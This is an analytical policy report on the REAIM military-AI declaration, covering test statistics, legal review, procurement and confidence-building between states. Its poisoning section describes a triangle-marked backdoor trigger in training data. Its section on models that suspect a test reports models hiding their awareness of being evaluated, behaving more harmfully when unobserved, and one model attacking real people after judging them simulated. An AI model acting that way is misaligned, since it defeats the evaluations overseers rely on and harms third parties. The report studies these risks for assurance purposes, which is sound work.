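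Under paragraph 15, TEVV should include "qualification and/or certification, where appropriate". Qualification usually means showing that a product meets the requirements for a particular role, and certification means that an authority formally confirms it. The requirements should be "proportionate to intended benefits and risks". Proportion to risk means a program that orders spare parts needs less proof than one that finds targets. Proportion to benefits is harder to interpret, because a ministry could argue either that a large benefit justifies the cost of thorough testing or that the army needs the weapon too badly to wait for it.

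The most useful part of the paragraph is the request to associate systems with "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated". British officials call such a set of conditions the operational design domain, which might cover terrain, weather, altitude, types of target and quality of the radio link. Civilian products need particular care because an enemy will try to deceive or jam them, a threat their original customers did not face. JSP 936 therefore tells buyers to identify this difference, the "military delta", and test for any loss of performance.

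But associating a system with its tested uses is weaker than restricting it to them. An army could label the drone software "tested over farmland by day", use it over a city at night, and still follow paragraph 15.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers run the drone software *n* times without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided that the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect another. To be 95% confident, the testers look for the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

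(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

Thirty trials without a failure support an upper bound of 1 in 10 on the failure rate, and 300 support a bound of 1 in 100. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure (2,995 by exact calculation), or about 4,740 trials in total if the software fails once. The software may fail far less often than the bound, since the calculation shows only that a higher rate would be hard to reconcile with the test results.

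Independent trials are difficult to obtain. Three thousand frames of video from a single flight show the same fields in the same light, so software that handles the first frame will probably handle the rest. If the frames come from 30 flights, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials would, which leaves a bound of 1 in 10.

The result also holds only for the conditions tested. If 2,700 of the trials took place by day and 300 at night, the bound for night use is 1 in 100, regardless of the overall record. An army that wants a bound of 1 in 1,000 for each of ten combinations of terrain and weather needs 30,000 trials. Strictly speaking, it has to repeat them after every software update, unless engineers can show that the update does not change the tested behaviour.

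Firing 30,000 shells to test a targeting program is impractical, so armies use simulations. These make trials cheaper but may differ from the battlefield, and JSP 936 requires officials to analyse any differences. It also requires a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure, without fixing a number. Judging by the arithmetic, this requirement should be expensive to meet for a program whose errors can kill.

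### Poisoned data and deliberate deception

The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to make the software fail. In paragraph 17, the states ask for stronger protection of the integrity of data (nobody has altered it), its availability (users can reach it when they need it) and its confidentiality (outsiders cannot read it). They single out data "poisoning" and name terrorist groups among the possible culprits. Poisoning may suit such groups because it requires access to the data but not conventional military power.

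An attacker poisons data by tampering with the examples a model learns from. Suppose the supplier of the drone software collects pictures of vehicles from the internet, and an enemy uploads several thousand pictures of tanks with a white triangle on the roof, all labelled as lorries. The model learns that a white triangle means a lorry. If the testers take their pictures from the same collection, the test will contain the same false labels and will count the model's mistakes as correct answers.

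Separate test data would remove the false labels, but the testers might still miss the weakness. If hardly any vehicle carries a white triangle today, 3,000 clean trials will probably not include one. The enemy could then paint a triangle on every tank on the day of the attack. A bound of 1 in 1,000 on the software's failure rate applies only in conditions like those of the test, and an opponent who knows the weakness can change those conditions.

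The best protection therefore starts before training. JSP 936 requires officials to record where data came from, beginning at the point of collection, and to keep training, test and verification data separate. Where possible, they should also collect the verification data separately. This would defeat the trick with the labels, but it would give less protection against a patient attacker who controls several sources.

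An opponent can also deceive a sound model after training. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives the example of changing a school bus's appearance so that a system mistakes it for a military transport. Paragraph 17 covers this kind of attack poorly because it deals with data, but paragraph 11 mentions "adversarial manipulation of data, models and outputs".

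### Models that suspect a test

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can behave differently if they detect that they are being tested, whereas an image classifier gives the same answer to the same picture on a test range and at the front. This matters for TEVV because defence organisations are moving quickly to use AI in planning and intelligence, as the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* reports, and language models are an obvious choice for such work.

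The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models before release. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a second AI agent commonly reviews a model's actions and the text in which the model plans them.

Testers cannot rely on such a review to reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper by the think tank IAPS, cites the institute's tests of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

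There is evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. Because the researchers changed the awareness themselves, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be. Apollo Research (2026), where Hobbhahn works, warns that a model capable of deception might appear benign in an evaluation and act differently once deployed.

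Suppose a planning assistant completes 3,000 trials without a harmful recommendation but, like Opus 4.6, recognises 80% of them as tests. Only the other 600 trials show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and they support an upper bound of 1 in 200 on the rate of harmful recommendations, rather than 1 in 1,000. This calculation is pessimistic. The 80% figure does not come from military trials, and a model that recognises a test may still act as it otherwise would. But the testers would need to show that it does, and paragraph 15 does not mention this.

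Models also make the opposite mistake of taking real situations for simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident during one of the institute's cyber evaluations, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real. Armies should take this advice seriously, because they train in exercises designed to look like war. If a planning assistant recommends shelling a hospital in an exercise, nobody should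 excuse the recommendation on the grounds that the assistant had recognised the exercise.

An army could reduce the problem by running a new system silently alongside human planners in real operations and comparing its advice with theirs. The inputs would be real, so the model would have nothing artificial to detect. This would reveal bad advice, but not what the model would do if it had the power to act, and it would cover only the operations under way at the time. Testers would have to keep counting failures after deployment.

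### AI assurance and the AGI clause

Paragraph 11 covers *AI assurance*, the work of giving people justified confidence in a system, which includes such tests. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written with the US Department of Defense in mind, bases assurance on explicit claims, each supported by evidence. For the drone software, a claim might be that it mistakes fewer than 1 tractor in 1,000 for an armoured vehicle in daylight. The evidence would include the trial results, the origins of the training pictures and a cyber security report. Explicit claims are useful because critics can challenge them more easily than a general statement that a system is "safe". The framework has three phases, in which a team prepares for assurance, establishes it and then maintains it while the system is in use.

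The endorsing states write that problems of reliability, security, bias and explainability "can be addressed by advancing the field of AI assurance", but they then warn that AI may improve too fast for assurance methods to keep up. They give artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as examples. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and ASI means AI that far surpasses them. Neither term has an agreed definition, and the declaration defines neither.

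In the declaration, governments admit that their means of checking the technology may fail, which is unusual in a statement on weapons policy. But they ask only that people anticipate the problem. They do not say how to recognise that assurance has fallen behind, or what a force should do then. JSP 936, by contrast, states that where the difficulties of assuring a system present too much risk, "AI must not be adopted". An equivalent sentence would make the declaration considerably stronger.

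The clause also treats a problem that has already begun as a future danger. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a study, based on 25 expert interviews, of how people's ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI could deteriorate. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) have since tracked the properties that make it possible to catch a model doing something undesirable, and found that many were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Their evidence comes from the most advanced general-purpose models, so it has little bearing on a classifier that finds tanks. But for an army that wants to use a general-purpose model of this kind in its headquarters, assurance methods may fall behind well before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived.

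### Legal review under Article 36

All these uncertainties also affect legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires these reviews. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Paragraph 16 of the declaration calls for such reviews of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods.

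More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, which requires these reviews, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct them. Governments usually keep reviews secret, so the true number may have been higher, and it may have grown since. Afina records that in 2025 states named legal review among their good practices. For many endorsing states, paragraph 16 is probably useful mainly as a reminder of a duty they already have.

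The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I but still conduct reviews. The United States does so expressly as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Buchan derives a similar duty from the first article of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "respect and ensure respect" for IHL. A state can hardly do that if it sends an unlawful weapon into battle. But this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36. It applies only when a weapon is about to enter service and covers only IHL, whereas Article 36 applies from the first study of a weapon and covers every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights law.

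A reviewer proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Decide whether the item is a new weapon, means or method of warfare.
2. Look for a specific ban or restriction, such as the treaty on chemical weapons.
3. If there is none, apply the general rules, such as the bans on indiscriminate attacks and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.
4. Approve the item, reject it, or approve it with conditions.

The reviewer considers a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Even so, nobody in a ministry can decide in advance whether an attack will cause excessive harm to civilians, because that depends on the target and on who is nearby. The commander has to judge it at the time. Buchan therefore regards conditions on a weapon's use as the most useful product of a review. In one of the article's examples, an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes soldiers from civilians well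 at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much worse otherwise. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that restricts the vehicle's use to those conditions. This resembles the tested use cases of paragraph 15, except that a commander who ignores the checklist may also be breaking the law.

Lawyers and engineers may disagree about what counts as enough evidence. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a system distinguishes soldiers from civilians, its good test results "may be more luck than judgement". The British JSP 936 takes nearly the opposite view, accepting that people may be unable to explain individual decisions and relying on performance in tests. The British view is stronger within the tested conditions, since 3,000 independent successes are very unlikely to be luck. Buchan's concern is valid outside those conditions, because an explanation allows someone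 to predict how a system will behave in a place where nobody has tried it. If there is no explanation, the reviewer should keep the conditions of use narrow. Buchan suggests limiting the system to defensive use or stable surroundings, or keeping it under direct human control at all times, and banning deployment if these restrictions are not enough.

Some people want reviewers to also apply the Martens Clause, a passage in older treaties and the protocol that refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". If the clause were a separate legal test, a weapon that kills people without human approval might fail it, however accurate the weapon was. Buchan rejects this reading because state practice does not support it, and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. Article 36 does not require an ethical review either, so a weapon can pass even if its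 makers ignore most of the declaration.

*A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), an Australian case study, observes that legal reviews typically happen late in acquisition, when designers can no longer easily respond to what the lawyers find. A lawyer who sees the drone software at the design stage can ask for a display of each target's surroundings, but one who first sees it a year later may only be able to forbid its use near farms.

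### A system that changes after its review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and software changes often. Buchan argues that a material change makes an existing weapon new. Software that defends a state's own networks needs a fresh review if programmers modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not need one. Australian guidance goes further by extending the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life cycle. Britain, in a 2016 statement that Buchan quotes, promised a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability.

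Buchan's two examples are easy because anyone can see what the change does. With machine learning, it is hard to predict a change's effect from its size. If engineers retrain the drone software on a few hundred pictures of snow, it might handle winter well but become worse at recognising ambulances, which they can discover only by testing. Officials therefore cannot decide whether a change is material, and thus whether the law requires a review, until testing is finished.

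Reviewers could deal with this by setting limits in advance. They might approve the drone software on the condition that it misidentifies fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles, and require a standard set of tests after every update. If an update exceeded the limit, the approval would be suspended until the lawyers had reviewed the software again. Other updates would need no new review. This would spare the reviewers a monthly review without leaving the decision to the engineers who want to release the update.

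A system that learns during operations is even harder to assess, because it may change a little every day without an identifiable update. The army could freeze the software before each mission, losing some of the benefit of learning, or repeat the tests at fixed intervals and accept some risk in between. If it can do neither, the reviewer has no stable version of the system to approve.

### Software that is not itself a weapon

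The other hard case is the decision-support system, which does not itself fire weapons. Buchan thinks many of these systems are still "means of warfare", a category that includes equipment with a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. By that standard, the Israeli targeting systems Gospel and Lavender need a review even though people make the final decisions, but a program for mapping terrain does not. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) similarly treats target-recognition software as a means of warfare, whether it runs in a missile or a data centre.

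Buchan applies this to a third Israeli system, Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes so that the armed forces can attack them there. That purpose obviously endangers families and neighbours. Buchan argues that a review must warn commanders of this danger, require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack, and stress the need to consider precautions, such as waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a smaller munition.

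American practice is narrower because the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. Its policy covers a targeting program only if the program is an integral part of one. Buchan considers Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system a single weapon system because an unbroken chain leads from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. Planning software such as Maven, where people choose the targets and assign the weapons, has no such chain and could go unreviewed under this approach, even though its mistakes can also kill people.

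The broad approach could cover more programs than any ministry has the lawyers to review. Commentators whom Buchan quotes would review any surveillance system that processes information "used in the targeting process". This could include a program that translates intercepted phone calls into English, or a chatbot that an analyst uses to summarise reports about a building. A workable rule would require review only if an error in the software's output could change whom or what the force attacks. The translation program would then need a review for use on intercepted calls, but not for use on administrative documents.

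Paragraph 16 repeats the phrase "weapons, means, and methods of warfare" without defining its terms, so each endorsing state can keep its own view on whether they cover decision-support systems. This is a significant weakness, since the declaration gives more attention to those systems than to autonomous weapons.

### The British standard

JSP 936 contains more demanding versions of these paragraphs. It applies throughout the UK Ministry of Defence, and Hogan Lovells describes it as the main British framework. The directive uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice.

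| Subject | Declaration | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| First risk assessment | Consider one before deployment | Must carry one out at the start of a project |
| Approval | Not covered | Depends on the risk; the two highest ratings go to a top official or, exceptionally, ministers |
| Limits of use | Associate systems with tested use cases | Must define the approved conditions, test at their edges and show safe behaviour beyond them |
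| Software updates | Update risk assessments | Must test both old and new behaviour |
| Legal advice | Conduct legal reviews | Must seek advice at the start and at later stages where relevant |
| Unacceptable risk | Not covered | Must halt development or use until the risk is manageable |

Project teams that cannot meet one of the directive's requirements may depart from it if they assess and manage the additional risk. The cover note describes the directive as in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist in November 2024.

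Some of the tools have since appeared, including a handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre that, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, applies the directive to each stage of a system's life. But Cockburn and Farrow (2026), in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, still found practical difficulties in implementing the directive's requirements.

An example from ordinary office work shows how hard it is to follow such rules across a large organisation. Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that a freedom of information request revealed that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. JSP 936 requires clear labels on documents produced with AI. The ministry may not have broken this rule, because the directive exempts common office tools where the risk is low, and labelling documents does not require a central register.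 But without a register, the ministry would find it difficult to know whether staff apply the labels.

JSP 936, Britain's detailed 2024 directive, singles out AI "in kinetic effects", meaning the use of physical force, for special attention. Someone still has to check these systems, and Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found that a range of factors limit both the supply of AI assurance services and the demand for them. The problem is likely to be worse for endorsing states that have yet to write a detailed directive.

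## Design, procurement and the role of companies

Engineers at a private company have usually decided much of what a military AI system can do before lawyers and testers examine it. In paragraph 9 of the declaration, the endorsing states ask everyone to develop and promote a "responsible by design" approach, which means building the principles of responsible use into a system "from the earliest planning stages" and applying them until it leaves service. The approach shares its name with the Global Commission's report.

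### Choices that operators inherit

The drone software from the previous section, which finds armoured vehicles in video, shows how a developer's early choices limit what users can do later. If the developer trains it only on pictures of farmland in summer, an operator in a desert can stop using it but cannot retrain it to recognise vehicles half buried in sand. Retraining requires new pictures and access to the model, which the contract may reserve for the supplier.

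The developer also decides what appears on the screen. For each object, the software calculates a confidence score between 0 and 1 and marks the object in red if the score passes a threshold, say 0.6. If the screen shows only the red mark, an object that scored 0.61 looks the same as one that scored 0.99. A commander might want to investigate anything above 0.6 in open country but ignore anything below 0.95 near a village, and cannot do so without seeing the scores. A programmer can add them to the display with little work early in development. They help only if the developer has also calibrated them, so that about 95 of every 100 objects with a score of 0.95 are armoured vehicles.

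Investigators rely on the logging function after something has gone wrong. If the software saves storage by deleting each frame after analysing it, they cannot later see what the operator saw, even if the ministry has a policy of keeping the audit trails in paragraph 18.

In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) find that "lawful by design", the legal side of this approach, has no settled meaning. It could mean writing legal rules into the software, conducting legal reviews and risk assessments during design, or holding companies to certain standards. The first is the most ambitious and probably the least promising, since nobody can judge in advance whether harm to civilians will be excessive. Bruun and Goussac also warn that good design alone cannot ensure compliance. A system with sensible built-in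 limits may still contribute to a violation if a force uses it in the wrong surroundings or its operators do not understand it.

### How a commitment reaches a company

The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 endorsers of the declaration, all of them states. Software companies are not among them, and their engineers may not know about REAIM. States can influence these companies mainly through procurement. A ministry that wants audit trails can require them in a contract, which gives the supplier a legal duty that the declaration itself does not create.

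SIPRI's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* divides a typical purchase into six phases. For the drone software, a commitment to audit trails might pass through them like this:

1. *Need.* The army decides that it wants to find armoured vehicles faster, and that it must be able to investigate mistakes.
2. *Specification.* Officials turn this into something testable: the software must store every flagged frame, with its score and the software version, for five years.
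3. *Tender.* Companies see the requirement before they bid and can include the cost of storage in their price.
4. *Selection.* Testers take a sample of flagged frames from each prototype and try to retrieve the records.
5. *Contract and delivery.* The supplier is paid in full only if the records are complete, and must keep the function working after updates.
6. *Review.* The army checks whether investigators have actually been able to use the records.

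If officials leave a requirement out of the specification, they may have to pay for a redesign later. SIPRI therefore recommends that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and documentation. The declaration mentions procurement only in paragraph 15, where the states want testing requirements integrated into it. They do not ask the same for logs, interfaces or training data.

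Many governments are trying to buy faster. Traditional procurement suits large hardware such as the F-35 fighter, which went from concept in the mid-1990s to first deliveries in 2011. Representatives of the defence technology companies Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI products take weeks or months. Britain now allows at most three years for digital programmes. Ukraine, which has endorsed the declaration, lets military units buy directly from an online marketplace of more than 1,000 products. The products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review, but SIPRI found few details of how the review works.

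States can buy AI quickly and still check it, but speed makes it tempting to take suppliers at their word. SIPRI argues that states need their own capacity to test suppliers' claims, or access to outside experts they trust. In November 2025 Britain began piloting the AI Model Arena, which evaluates models against the defence ministry's benchmarks. Advai, a British company, helped develop it, so governments may still rely partly on industry for the tools they use to check suppliers.

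Smaller states have less choice. Arguello, in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, warns that a state can become dependent on the suppliers of the AI it imports, and proposes five governance questions to ask before signing a contract. The danger is greatest with "AI as a service", where the supplier keeps updating the product, usually through the cloud, so the buyer never receives a finished system that it can test once and keep.

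### UNIDIR's procurement exercise

A tabletop exercise at UNIDIR's 2025 regional consultations gives some idea of what officials under pressure would demand of suppliers. In the scenario, a conflict was escalating and the buyers had two months to acquire AI for electronic warfare, a surveillance swarm and a decision-support system that would also advise on the use of force.

UNIDIR offered ten measures, and each participant voted for three per capability. Two were regular reviews, one of legality and one of performance. Third-party audits, complete control of maintenance, and complete control of decommissioning would give the buyer more independence. Four others were access to all pre-deployment information, including training data and test protocols; digital forensics; a supplier's guarantee of consistent reliability; and disclosure of vulnerabilities discovered after the sale. The tenth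 was a "backdoor" through which the supplier could monitor the system for new weaknesses.

The table shows the most popular measure in each region, with its share of that region's votes, from the annex to Afina's report.

| Region | Electronic warfare | Surveillance swarm | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Pre-deployment information, 20.7% | Reliability, 22.7% | Reliability, 20.9% |
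| Asia-Pacific | Performance reviews and reliability, 18.9% each | Reliability, 23.9% | Disclosure of vulnerabilities, 20% |
| Europe and North America | Legal reviews, 23.3% | Reliability, 18.8% | Digital forensics, 19.4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Reliability, 29.2% | Legal reviews, 25% | Legal reviews, 18.5% |
| West Asia and the Middle East | Pre-deployment information and digital forensics, 18.2% each | Reliability, 22.7% | Legal reviews, 17.6% |

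For the swarm, which has to navigate by itself in changing surroundings, reliability received the most votes in four of the five regions. Participants cared more about the law for decision support, explaining that advice on the use of force directly affects how an army applies IHL. Legal reviews received between 16% and 19% of the votes for decision support in every region, whereas for electronic warfare their share ranged from 3% in West Asia and the Middle East to 23.3% in Europe and North America.

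The regions differed most clearly over whom to trust. Complete control of maintenance received 12% to 17% of the votes on each capability in Africa and in West Asia and the Middle East, but about 3% in Europe and North America. Some participants in West Asia and the Middle East linked this preference to the large share of research that government agencies do there, and to fear of outside interference. Europeans and North Americans were more open to third-party audits, which received 16.1% of their votes on decision support, against 1.1% in Asia-Pacific. Very few participants in any region wanted the backdoor.

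Most of those who wanted complete control of maintenance also said they lacked the people and skills to maintain such advanced technology. A clause giving an army control of maintenance is of little use if the army must then hire the supplier to do it. Decommissioning also received few votes, never more than 6.5% in any region, although paragraph 9 extends responsible design to that stage. Few people with two months to buy a system think about how to delete its data ten years later.

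The percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest. All the Latin American percentages for electronic warfare are multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that eight people cast 24 votes, so each vote was worth about four percentage points. The published European and North American shares for decision support add up to only 93%. In Europe and North America, pre-deployment information, control of maintenance and reliability together took 23.3% of the electronic-warfare votes. Afina describes their combined share as substantial in every region, but three measures out of ten would get 30% if people voted at random. Afina presents the results as indicative of the participants' priorities, not as regional positions, and they should be read only in that way.

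### Paragraphs 25 to 28

The last four paragraphs of the declaration cover work with industry, academia and civil society. In paragraph 25, the states invite everyone to take part in joint initiatives and to support "foundational research" on AI security and reliability. They name interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its outputs, and robustness research, which aims to keep a model working when conditions change or an enemy interferes. Both would make the testing and legal review described in the previous section easier. The paragraph mentions no funding, institution or timetable.

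Paragraph 26 is about raising awareness of the three REAIM documents in each state's own industry. This could be useful and inexpensive for a state with a large defence industry. It is less useful to a state that buys its AI abroad, particularly from American companies, whose government has not endorsed the declaration. Officials at the UNIDIR consultations also said that some states have little leverage over proprietary systems or insight into how they work. A buyer can still put its expectations into the contract if the supplier wants the sale enough to accept them.

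Paragraph 27 invites industry and others to address "design challenges around human-machine interaction and user interfaces proactively". The wording is odd because the invitation in paragraph 7 already includes companies, so the states are inviting industry to invite industry. The confidence display is one such design challenge. It should prompt users to check the system's output, but automation bias makes this harder to achieve because a screen that looks authoritative may discourage checking.

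In paragraph 28, the states call on future REAIM hosts to strengthen links with industry so that they can jointly turn principles into "practical recommendations and guidance". Kenya, the next host, could publish model contract clauses or a standard format for logs, or it could limit itself to another trade exhibition.

None of the four paragraphs gives a company a duty. The states do not ask companies to disclose test results, report faults or refuse unlawful orders for equipment, and they offer companies no way to endorse the text. This is partly because IHL applies mainly to states. But the states could have made a more specific invitation without making it binding. Paragraph 27, for example, could easily have included the vulnerability disclosures in UNIDIR's exercise.

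### Expertise and influence

The case for working closely with companies is that they know the technology and, as Khotcholava (2026) points out in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, make the design choices that shape it. Officials who write rules without engineers may require something impossible, such as a full explanation of every neural network output, or overlook something easy, such as putting a date on each image. Participants in the UNIDIR consultations considered structured contact with industry necessary for putting the principles into practice.

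The argument against involving companies is that they may shape the rules to suit themselves. In a November 2026 SIPRI essay, *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture*, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun describe a form of regulatory capture in which engagement becomes undue influence over policies, norms and standards. States insist that decisions on governance remain theirs alone, but Blanchard and Bruun argue that formal control over a decision does not make it independent. They say policymakers also need "informed authority", which includes the ability to set the terms on which industry takes part.

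This could happen without bribery or bad faith. In a hypothetical case, a group of states drafts guidance on logging and asks three large suppliers what is feasible. All three say that storing every flagged frame would slow their products, and suggest storing a daily summary, which their products already do. The claim may be true, and a ministry with its own engineers can test it in a week. A ministry without them will probably accept the summary, and the guidance will then describe what the companies already sell. A start-up whose product does store every flagged frame will gain no advantage from it.

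Suppliers try to influence how governments buy. SIPRI's procurement study reports that newer American defence companies have been particularly active in presenting procurement reform as essential to national security, and warns that close collaboration may let industry shape military requirements. Lobbying for faster purchases does not in itself amount to industry capture, and the companies have a point, because there is a long-standing consensus that existing procedures are too bureaucratic. The test for capture is whether a government that speeds up its purchases also keeps the checks that suppliers find inconvenient.

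Companies may also know less about IHL than governments assume. Bruun and Goussac found few references to IHL on the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Palantir, Helsing, Lockheed Martin and Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because a company can employ specialist lawyers without advertising it. But it suggests that few companies treat legal expertise as a selling point, and many start-ups could not afford specialist lawyers. A state that asks a supplier to make a system "lawful by design" should therefore explain what the law requires and check the result itself.

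These objections are stronger against relying on companies than against talking to them. States could ask companies what is technically possible, publish the answers, have independent engineers check them, and write the rules without the suppliers taking part. Paragraph 28 of the declaration instead calls for *jointly* translating principles into guidance, with no safeguard against undue influence.

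### UNIDIR's framework for industry

UNIDIR and the UN human rights office are jointly developing a text that addresses companies directly, the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*. It will consist of voluntary principles and practical guidelines, and should set out what responsible conduct involves for companies and what governments can expect when they buy. In October 2026 UNIDIR was still promoting the framework as vital for states, and no final version is known to have appeared.

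Companies could come under pressure to follow a voluntary framework in two ways. A ministry could copy the framework's guidelines into its contracts, which would spare small states the work of drafting their own. Participants in the consultations also thought that buyers might come to expect companies to be open about responsible practices, so a company that wasn't would lose sales. Both depend on buyers being willing to reject a good product from a supplier that ignores the guidelines, and an army at war may be unwilling to do that.

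The framework also faces the risk that Blanchard and Bruun describe. Its named contributors include Microsoft and Hitachi America, while others have chosen to remain anonymous. Microsoft also helps fund UNIDIR's programme on security and technology. The funding does not show that Microsoft has shaped the text, and UNIDIR also involves governments, academics and civil society. Anonymous contributions are harder to defend, because outsiders who do not know who proposed a guideline cannot tell whose interests it serves.

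### Limits set by a company

A company can also set its own limits. In early 2026 the American AI company Anthropic was in dispute with the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, over limits on the use of its models. On 27 February Pete Hegseth, the department's head, announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security". ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty*, a think-tank commentary, describes this as regulatory capture in reverse, in which the state captures companies whose technology has become critical.

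The two kinds of capture can coexist. A government may depend on a company's advice about rules and still punish that company for refusing to allow a particular use. Usage limits give the supplier a way to prevent harm that the customer's rules would allow. But company managers set these limits without a public vote and can drop them when the market or the government changes. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* (2026), written with the peace organisation PAX, concludes that companies have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines.

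The declaration would not have settled the Anthropic dispute even if the United States had endorsed it, because the endorsing states do not ask suppliers to limit military uses or governments to respect such limits. An endorsing state that wants a limit to last would do better to write it into its own doctrine and procurement rules, where it would still apply after a change of supplier.

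## Sharing information between states

Paragraphs 22 to 24 of the declaration concern what governments can tell and teach one another. Limits in a state's doctrine do little to reassure rivals that cannot see them. Paragraph 23 covers *confidence-building measures*, which are voluntary steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding between states.

### Confidence-building and arms control

A confidence-building measure leaves a state's arsenal as it is. For example, a government may warn its neighbours of a large exercise so that they do not mistake it for an invasion. Arms control restricts the weapons that states may have or use, and verification checks whether they comply. For example, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The declaration contains no caps or inspections.

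The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, is a useful model of confidence-building. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft had harassed each other at close range, and some ships had collided. The agreement barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Each side also had to give notice of dangerous activities on the high seas, and officers met every year to review what had gone wrong. The agreement did not require either navy to give up any ships. Dangerous encounters became rarer but did not stop. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over passage through territorial waters.

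Unlike the declaration, the agreement was legally binding. It also dealt with conduct that both crews could see, such as a destroyer aiming its guns at a passing ship. A crew can't see whether engineers have tested the software in an unmanned boat, or whether a recent update changed how the boat reacts to radar. Collisions also endangered sailors on both sides, which gave both navies a reason to be careful, whereas the owner of an unmanned boat risks only money.

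The model works better for rules about how machines behave than for rules about their code. Two navies could agree to keep unmanned boats at least 500 metres from each other's ships, and radar would show whether they did. The states do not suggest such a rule in paragraph 23, but their open-ended list leaves room for one.

### The four measures in paragraph 23

If two neighbouring states fly AI-enabled surveillance drones along a tense border, each of the four items in paragraph 23 could help them in a different way.

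Item (a) covers the exchange of "appropriate information" on policies, principles, governance structures and oversight arrangements, as well as methods for legal reviews and risk assessments. For example, a state could tell its neighbour that one of its officers must approve any shot at a drone. It could also share the list of questions its lawyers ask about new software, which a smaller ministry might adopt. The states mention military academies as one channel, perhaps because officers who study together find it easier to talk later.

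Item (b) encourages seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and dialogue between regions. In a tabletop exercise, staff from two neighbouring states could play out an incident in which a drone loses its radio link and crosses the border. They might discover, without revealing any code, that each side expected the other to call first.

Under item (c), governments would explore visits to facilities or centres of excellence. Visitors could meet the testers and watch a demonstration, but the software they saw might not be the version used on the border. Engineers can check whether two copies of a program match by computing a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. To allow that check, the host would have to let visitors examine a drone in service. Few armies would accept this form of verification from a rival.

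Item (d) is about crisis communication. A direct line between duty officers would let the drone's owner explain within minutes that it had lost control of the drone. This may be the most useful of the four measures, yet the states ask governments only to consider it. The line helps only if somebody with authority answers. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

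### The national-security exception

Governments should share the information in item (a) "where consistent with national security", and item (c) has a similar condition. No outside body rules on this, so each state decides for itself when the exception applies. Formally, the condition adds little, because all four measures are already voluntary and apply only "as appropriate". Its main effect is probably to reassure defence ministries that endorsing the declaration will not expose their secrets.

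The table gives a plausible division of what a cautious ministry would release to a rival.

| Information | Release? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
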